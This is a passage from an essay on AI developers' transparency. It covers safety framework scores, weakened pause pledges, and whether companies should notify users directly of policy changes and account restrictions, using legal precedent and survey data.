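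The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers concluded that transparency had got worse, and they may well be right, but they had also changed the questions and added companies that disclosed little. Those changes could lower the average even if no company disclosed less than before. The range of scores within one edition is more informative. In 2025, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so a company can clearly disclose nearly everything on the list.

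The index measures only disclosure. A company could describe a careless practice in full and earn the points for it, so even a steady rise in scores wouldn't show that developers were behaving better.

### Better documents and better conduct

Safety frameworks are closer to conduct because they set out what a developer intends to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34% of the maximum, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

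These scores may be unfairly low, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices. So the researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matched the best existing framework on each criterion. That framework would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
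| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

Even the best companies do poorly on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. But governance measures, such as appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors, don't require a scientific breakthrough, and some companies have already committed to them. Still, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

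All twelve frameworks were public, so each company could read what its rivals had promised. If publication alone pushed developers to match each other, we might expect the median score to be closer to the ceiling. But the scores cover only one point in time, and some companies may have been catching up. We also can't tell from them whether public scoring encourages companies to improve out of concern for their reputations, as Stelling and colleagues hope it will.

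They also scored only what companies had written, so a developer could get no credit for excellent practices it never mentioned, or full marks for a promise it ignored.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade practice as well. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. In the risk assessment category, they graded the tests companies had carried out rather than those they had promised. The current harms category includes safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.

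| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
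| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F | F |

Five of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta's overall grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. The reviewers found the frameworks had "weak teeth", meaning they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release.

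xAI is the plainest example. It had published and updated a framework, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, had no published framework and still did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. Chinese regulation may partly explain this, and the category mixes very different things, so it would be wrong to conclude that frameworks make no difference. The companies with the two best framework grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, also did relatively well in the other two categories.

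The trend in the grades may not reflect changes in what companies did. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes its editions easier to compare than those of the transparency index. But each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence, so a drop from C+ to C could as easily mean that a reviewer was stricter as that the company did worse. The institute also added two indicators on harms and military use, areas where several companies had recently drawn criticism.

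Even with those doubts, these grades provide little evidence that publishing frameworks has made developers safer. The reviewers concluded that companies' promises are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### Do developers promise less when promises bind them?

Disclosure could make commitments weaker. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop training if a model passes a certain test. If the model passes and training continues, anyone can see that the developer broke its promise, and California can now fine it. A cautious lawyer would recommend writing only that the developer "may consider" stopping, because it could then continue training without breaking its promise.

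There is plenty of evidence that commitments have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Zhu's count of revisions also supports this, and the vaguer wording on security audits in Anthropic's compliance document may be another example.

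The cause is much less certain. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout frameworks that companies wrote before California could fine them. Developers might have been preparing for the law, but many were probably vague for other reasons. The researchers suggest technical uncertainty, since it is hard to promise a specific safeguard against an ability that no model has yet.

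Competition is probably a bigger reason for the weaker pledges to pause than fear of fines. A developer that stops while its rivals continue could lose far more than it would pay in fines, which fits Anthropic's own explanation for dropping its pledge. Fear of fines also doesn't explain why a company would make its promise depend on what its competitors do.

Public criticism may also discourage specific promises, even without a law. After Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, the institute's reviewers told it to reverse the change, and journalists reported the retreat widely. A company that had never promised to pause would have avoided both. If critics are harder on broken promises than on the absence of promises, a company may best protect its reputation by promising very little.

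To isolate the law's effect, researchers could compare changes in the wording of one developer's framework, which California can enforce, with changes in its voluntary promises, such as those in blog posts or summit pledges. If only the enforceable promises became vaguer, that would suggest the law was the cause. Zhu's comparison of revisions before and after SB 53 can't answer this question because it measured how fully developers announced their changes.

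### The missing study of direct notice

No published study appears to isolate how notifying users directly affects what an AI developer does. None of the interviews, surveys or indices compares a developer that sent its users a notice with a similar one that only posted the information.

Emailing half of a developer's users about a new policy would be an easy experiment to run, but it would mostly show how users react. The same staff set the policy for both halves, so if the emails made them more careful, both groups would benefit and would look alike. To see an effect on the developer, researchers would need to compare several companies or products, only some of which were required to notify users. They would also need a comparable count from before and after the requirement began, such as how many suspensions each company reversed on appeal.

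## Should developers do more than publish?

Without such a study, the case for direct notice rests largely on argument. Much of that argument comes from older disputes over how governments should announce their laws and how courts should warn people whose rights are at stake. It suggests that publication is usually enough for a general document such as a safety framework, as long as somebody competent reads it. When a developer makes a decision about one user, it should normally tell that user. Changes to the rules are a harder case because users can act on only some of them.

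### Why publish rules that few people read?

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tried to make laws and failed in eight ways. One was keeping the rules secret from the people who had to obey them. Fuller thought nobody could have a moral duty to follow a rule that the ruler had hidden from them.

Fuller gave several reasons to publish laws even if hardly anyone reads them. If only one person in a hundred looks up the rules for her trade, she still has a right to find them, and the government can't know in advance who she will be. Many others follow rules they have never read by copying people who know them. Publication also lets the public criticise bad rules and check whether officials are keeping to the rules they announced.

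Most of this applies well to a safety framework. Very few of Claude's users will have read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but because Anthropic had published the earlier versions, Zhu could count the promises it dropped. The point about copying applies less well. A new shopkeeper can watch other shopkeepers, whereas people mostly use chatbots alone and don't see which requests got somebody else suspended.

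But Fuller was defending publication against secrecy, and he was writing about states that have courts. Before a court punishes someone for breaking a law she has never read, it normally tells her the charge and lets her answer it. Publishing the rules may be enough for a legislature partly because courts notify the accused directly. A developer can suspend an account first and explain later, or not at all.

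The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted legislators to do much more than print their laws. In *Of Promulgation of the Laws and Promulgation of the Reasons Thereof*, he wrote that a printed law can have "more of the appearance than the reality of promulgation". He wanted people to remember the law and to be able to look it up whenever they were in doubt. Some of his methods, such as having schoolchildren recite the legal code and churches read it aloud, would not suit a modern company.

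His more modest ideas are still useful. He proposed dividing the code so that each group would get the part that concerned it. The rules for a market would hang in the market, and the law on contracts would appear in the margin of the paper people wrote them on. A developer could do something similar by showing its rule on security work when a user starts a security task. The user would have to read only one rule, when she had a reason to care about it.

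### Can other people read the policies for users?

Most users would probably gain more from one competent person reading a policy than from trying to read it themselves. *Government in Ignorance of the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article calling for better publication of American regulations, described prompt information about them as important "to the citizen and to his legal advisor". Few people have a lawyer to advise them about chatbots, but academics, journalists and business customers do read the policies. The drinking-water reports also suggest that suppliers can improve because they expect someone to look, and that mailing every customer brings no reliable further gain.

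Some information may be more useful, and safer, if it is not made public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts. The proposed recipients do not include users. Governments would receive the most information, including details of models still in training. Other developers would learn about risks and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive methods, and only if they contributed information of their own.

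Kolt and colleagues say that to use such reports well, a government body must be able to keep them secure, understand them, respond with real authority, and act impartially. If a developer found that its new model was unexpectedly good at designing viruses, national security specialists could ask for further tests or propose new controls. An ordinary subscriber could cancel their subscription, but that would not address the danger.

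Publishing everything could also do harm. Attackers might use a detailed report, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously. Three of the ten authors, including Kolt, worked at Google DeepMind or did this research there, and developers have an obvious interest in keeping their failures out of the news. Kolt and colleagues' proposal also allows developers' names to be removed from some reports to protect their reputations. That may encourage developers to be honest with competitors, but it would also weaken the fear of embarrassment that seems to have improved water suppliers and hospitals.

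The argument is mostly persuasive for severe risks, but it doesn't apply to decisions about individual users, and Kolt and colleagues don't claim that it does. If OpenAI wrongly flags a security consultant, no regulator will notice. The consultant also knows that her client gave her permission to attack its network, which neither OpenAI nor the regulator knows.

Other readers also have their own interests. Journalists led with the cruelty ban in Anthropic's new usage policy, and Canadian ministers wanted OpenAI to report more people. A user can benefit greatly from expert readers and still need to be told how a policy applies to her.

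### What American courts require

American law has a well-known standard for deciding when publication isn't enough. It comes from the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (full text on FindLaw). A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts into a fund worth nearly $3 million, and in 1947 it asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period the accounts covered.

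The bank announced the case in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The notice listed the trusts but not the people who benefited from them. This satisfied New York law, but the Supreme Court held that it was unconstitutional for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank already had. The Court said notice has to be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to tell people about the case and give them a chance to object, and called anything less "a mere gesture". The bank should at least have sent those beneficiaries a letter by ordinary mail.

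Publication was enough for people whom the bank couldn't identify with reasonable effort, or whose interest in the fund was remote. The Court didn't want the cost of finding them to use up the savings that made the fund worthwhile. It has since been fairly critical of publication where a better method exists. In a railroad bankruptcy case reproduced by Justia, a legal website, it called published notice "a poor, and sometimes a hopeless, substitute" for serving someone directly. In another case on Justia, it applied the 1950 standard to Kentucky tenants facing eviction.

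When the bank first invested the beneficiaries' money, it sent them the part of the law that described how a court would settle the accounts. The Court said that sending a copy of the law months or years in advance didn't replace notice of the actual case. A developer that relies on terms a user accepted at sign-up is in a similar position. The user may have agreed that the developer could suspend her account, but she can't know from those terms that it has decided to.

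The Court also explained why the bank didn't have to reach everyone. All the beneficiaries wanted the fund run honestly, so if most of them heard about the case, someone would probably object, and a successful objection would help the rest. This is a good argument for only publishing a change to a safety framework, because one effective critic can protect everybody. It fails for a suspended account, because if OpenAI mistakes a novelist for a would-be killer, no other user's complaint will get her account back.

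### How far the standard applies to a company

The standard doesn't legally bind a developer that suspends a customer. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what states can do, and it applied to the bank's case because a state court was about to end people's rights. A private company acting on its own is bound mainly by its contracts and ordinary legislation. The stakes are usually lower too. The beneficiaries would have lost their claims permanently, while a suspended user can often open an account with a rival the same day, though she may still lose years of saved conversations or a tool her work depends on.

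The standard also covers decisions about particular people's rights. A legislature that passes a general law doesn't have to write to every citizen. A developer acts more like a legislature when it rewrites its framework and more like a court when it restricts an account. The comparison is limited, because citizens can vote legislators out but users can't vote on a framework.

The standard does, however, work well as a test of whether a company is making a serious effort. The Court took part of it from business, asking whether a newspaper notice would satisfy "a prudent man of business, counting his pennies", who wanted to reach people whose addresses he had on file. OpenAI promises its subscribers 30 days' notice of a price rise, so it has a way to reach them. An email also costs far less than a letter did in 1950. If a developer will write to customers about their bills but not about losing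 access, cost is unlikely to be the reason.

### What a user could do with a notice

A user might want notice of a policy change so that she can choose, object or appeal. To choose, she needs to hear about the change before it takes effect and have a real alternative. She has an alternative if a developer starts training on conversations, but not if it drops a promise about biological weapons.

Objecting is less promising. A company has normally decided on new terms by the time it announces them, and one subscriber's complaint won't have much influence. Thousands of complaints might, or one from a large business customer. But people can only object together if they hear about the change at about the same time, which is more likely with an email than with a web page they may find months apart.

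The case for notifying users of a restriction is strongest when they can appeal, since they can't challenge a decision they don't know about. When a reviewer reverses a restriction on appeal, the developer also learns that its software or staff made a mistake, and it can count these reversals. Without notices, that count would be too low because some users wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

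Developers also have a reason to tell users even when it wouldn't change what users do. If a subscriber picks one model and gets another, the developer has given her a false belief about what she is paying for. Leaving her with that belief is close to deceiving her, even if the truth wouldn't have made her cancel. This reason only requires a developer to correct false impressions it has created, such as the one given by the model name on the screen. It doesn't require an email about every clause in a safety framework she has never heard of.

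### The case against more disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure to ordinary people mostly fail. Such laws depend on lawmakers picking the right information, companies explaining it properly, and people reading it, understanding it and using it to make a better decision. A failure at any of these five steps can ruin the result. As a made-up example, if each step went well 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole series would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

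Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that disclosures accumulate. Each may be reasonable alone, but a person receives them from her bank, her doctor, her employer and every website she visits. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends almost nobody, and they may then feel they have dealt with a problem that needed a real rule. Many people would rather have good advice, or a product that is safe to begin with, than study these choices.

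This is a very good argument against emailing a framework to every user, and the figures on how few people read contracts support it. It is also a reason not to let developers keep harmful practices just because they disclose them. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with disclosures meant to guide people through complicated and unfamiliar choices. A user will probably read a message saying that the company has suspended her account, because it contains a single fact about her that she urgently wants to know.

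Users tire of frequent notices, even short ones. Suppose a developer sends 20 notices a year and only one calls for action. A user who deletes all 20 unread has made the right decision 19 times, so it is hard to call her careless, but she will miss the one that mattered. The best remedy is to send fewer notices. A developer should announce minor changes only on its website, and lawmakers should be reluctant to require notice of every revision.

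A notice can also reassure people falsely. If OpenAI labels only some of the answers that come from a substitute model, users will reasonably assume that an unlabelled answer came from the model they chose. Some will be wrong, and more confident in their mistake than they would have been without labels. Similarly, someone who gets a monthly email about trivial changes may assume that the company would have mentioned a serious one. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a few kinds of event, telling users what they are, and notifying them every time one occurs.

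### Would notices help people evade safeguards?

Kolt and colleagues list misuse of disclosed information among the main obstacles to their proposal, and they would share that information only with recipients that have good security. Developers can make the same objection to user notices with more force, because some of the recipients will be the people the safeguards are supposed to stop.

Bentham considered a version of this problem. He accepted that if a legal code had loopholes for cheating creditors or evading taxes, it was better for people not to find them, but he implied that no other kind of law would benefit from being unknown. If he was right, a safeguard that stops working once people know the rule is a bad safeguard.

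Faulting AI developers for all secrecy is too harsh, because a good rule may need a secret method of enforcement. A bank tells its customers that fraud is forbidden without telling them which payment patterns set off an alarm. Developers can likewise publish a rule without revealing how they enforce it.

How much an attacker learns also depends on the penalty. He will notice a suspension anyway, so explaining which rule he broke gives him little help. But telling him about a hidden restriction might prompt him to open a new account. Honest users can't discover hidden restrictions either, so disclosing them would help those users but could also help attackers. Whether developers should disclose them probably depends on data that only developers have, such as how many restricted accounts belong to real attackers.

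### Would notices shift responsibility to users?

Telling users more makes it easier for a developer to blame them afterwards. Prosecutors in the Florida case could use Anthropic's privacy policy in much the same way. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers gave worse advice after disclosing their conflict of interest.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked for signs of this in how companies write. They used Google to search the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "responsibility" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. Of these, 38 were updates such as blog posts about new policies, 28 were opinion pieces and nine were help or research pages.

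De and colleagues found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would face consequences if someone got hurt. Google, for example, warned that people may trust an AI system more than they should, and its rules on prohibited uses told users how to behave. The researchers read such rules as shifting part of the burden of safety to users. But Google also wrote that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", so it was not leaving safety entirely to its customers.

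This was an interpretation of the documents rather than a count, and one researcher coded most of them. A search for "responsibility" is also bound to find pages about sharing responsibility. The researchers searched for "accountability" too and still found little about who would answer for harm, which is more telling. But the documents can't show whether companies have escaped blame by publishing them. Finding that out would require looking at lawsuits or complaints.

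De and colleagues suggest toolkits that would teach people to notice vague promises and ask who is accountable. These might well help teachers and journalists. But ordinary users would have one more thing to study, which seems an odd remedy when companies already ask too much of them.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by wording notices carefully. They can state what they did, as in "We have limited your account because of a message on 4 May", rather than impose a duty that almost nobody will perform, as in "You are responsible for checking our policies regularly". Lawmakers can also specify that sending a notice doesn't release a company from its other duties, as the three state laws on frontier AI already do for publication.

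### What users say they want

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in several countries between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. The survey covered 13 kinds of transparency, such as citing sources, showing how confident the model is, explaining how a company uses personal data, and offering recourse when something goes wrong.

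Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5, and said whether the AI tool they used had it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so that a 4 became 75, and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available. For end-users, average importance was 82 and average availability was 47, a gap of 35 points. For builders, the gap was 17 points. The two groups gave the features similar importance ratings, but builders were more likely to say their tools had them.

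The size of the gap doesn't mean much by itself, because it subtracts a percentage of people from a rating. The difference between builders and end-users is more interesting. The major companies all publish privacy policies, but 66% of end-users said privacy information was available, compared with about 80% of builders. Only 29% of end-users had heard of or used a system card, compared with 73% of builders. The groups may have been thinking of different tools, but publication seems to work much better for people who already know where to look.

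All participants rated everything as fairly important, so the survey's forced choices are a better guide to their priorities. Participants imagined getting an answer from a chatbot and picked the three features they would find most useful. They all did this for the same low-stakes question, and end-users then did it for a question about health.

| Feature | Low-stakes question (all 400) | Health question (250 end-users) |
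|---|---|---|
| Sources | 64% | 74% |
| Plain explanation | 74% | 66% |
| Confidence of the model | 48% | 39% |
| Limits on what to use it for | 14% | 44% |
| Training data | 20% | 22% |
| Privacy | 18% | 11% |
| Recourse | 8% | 8% |
| Independent audit | 6% | 4% |

The most striking change was in usage limits, which 12% of end-users chose for the low-stakes question and 44% chose for the health question. People seem to want to know a system's limits when a mistake could hurt them, which fits Bentham's idea of displaying a rule where it applies. But these limits were mainly about when to rely on the answer, not what a company forbids.

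The 8% figure for recourse is weak evidence that users care little about appeals, because the question was about judging an answer and nobody in the scenario had lost an account. People might choose very differently just after a suspension. The 13 features didn't include notice of a policy change or an account restriction, so the survey didn't measure how many people want either.

The researchers also held a focus group with 20 of the end-users, who talked a lot about the companies as well as the answers. One asked, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" A regulator that did the job well might satisfy that person, even if they never received a notice.

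### Applying the arguments

These arguments give different results depending on what a developer has to tell.

| What the developer could tell users | What a user could do with it | Who else could act | What seems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole safety framework | very little | regulators, researchers, other developers | publish it, and report sensitive details to a regulator |
| A weakened commitment | leave or complain | the same groups, and journalists | publish a plain list of what has become weaker, and write to customers if the company used the promise to attract them |
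| A changed usage rule | adjust or leave | business customers and their lawyers | give direct notice in advance if a user could lose something by carrying on as before |
| A restriction on one account | appeal, or stop relying on the product | almost nobody | tell her, with a reason and a way to appeal, unless this would endanger someone |

The options at either end of the table leave little to argue about. Fuller's reasons for publication all apply to a framework, and the people best able to judge it don't need to be emailed about it. Kolt and colleagues would add confidential reports, which can exist alongside a published version. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections would be strongest if a developer sent the whole document to millions of people.

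The same objections barely apply to telling users that their account has been restricted. The message is short, rare and personal, and no expert is likely to act on the user's behalf. Even someone who thinks most disclosure is useless could support sending it. People still disagree about whether to hide restrictions from suspected attackers, and how long to delay a notice when the police are involved.

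Deciding whether to notify users of a changed usage rule takes more judgement. If a developer bans something it used to allow, people who do it need to know before the ban starts. If it relaxes a rule, publication is enough, because nobody will lose an account by following the stricter version. Anthropic's change of threshold from learning of a violation to suspecting one is harder to classify. An honest user can't do much to avoid suspicion, but a small business that depends on Claude might keep copies of its work elsewhere or arrange a second supplier, which is probably reason enough to send an email.

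A developer could try to reduce notice fatigue by emailing only the users a change affects. But it might have to search users' conversations to find them, and some people would mind that more than an unnecessary email. Showing the new rule to anyone who starts a relevant task would require less searching. The developer may not have contact details for people who use a deployer's product, so it could require the deployer to pass the notice on.

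The positions differ most when a company weakens a commitment. When Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, hardly any of its users could have done anything useful about it, and one well-informed critic could speak for all of them. That favours publishing alone, provided the company lists the change plainly enough for the critic to find it. But some customers may have chosen Claude because of Anthropic's reputation for caution. If a company has advertised a promise to its customers, it seems only fair to tell them in a similar way when it withdraws the promise. Customers who never heard of the promise have less reason to expect a message.

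Better evidence could settle questions such as how many people would read the email and whether any would leave, but not whether people are owed a notice they will probably ignore. Suppose a trial found that only one in 200 suspended users appealed after learning the reason. Someone who judges disclosure by whether it leads to better decisions might think the notices had mostly failed. By the standard in the bank's case, the notices would have succeeded if they gave the other 199 a fair chance to object.
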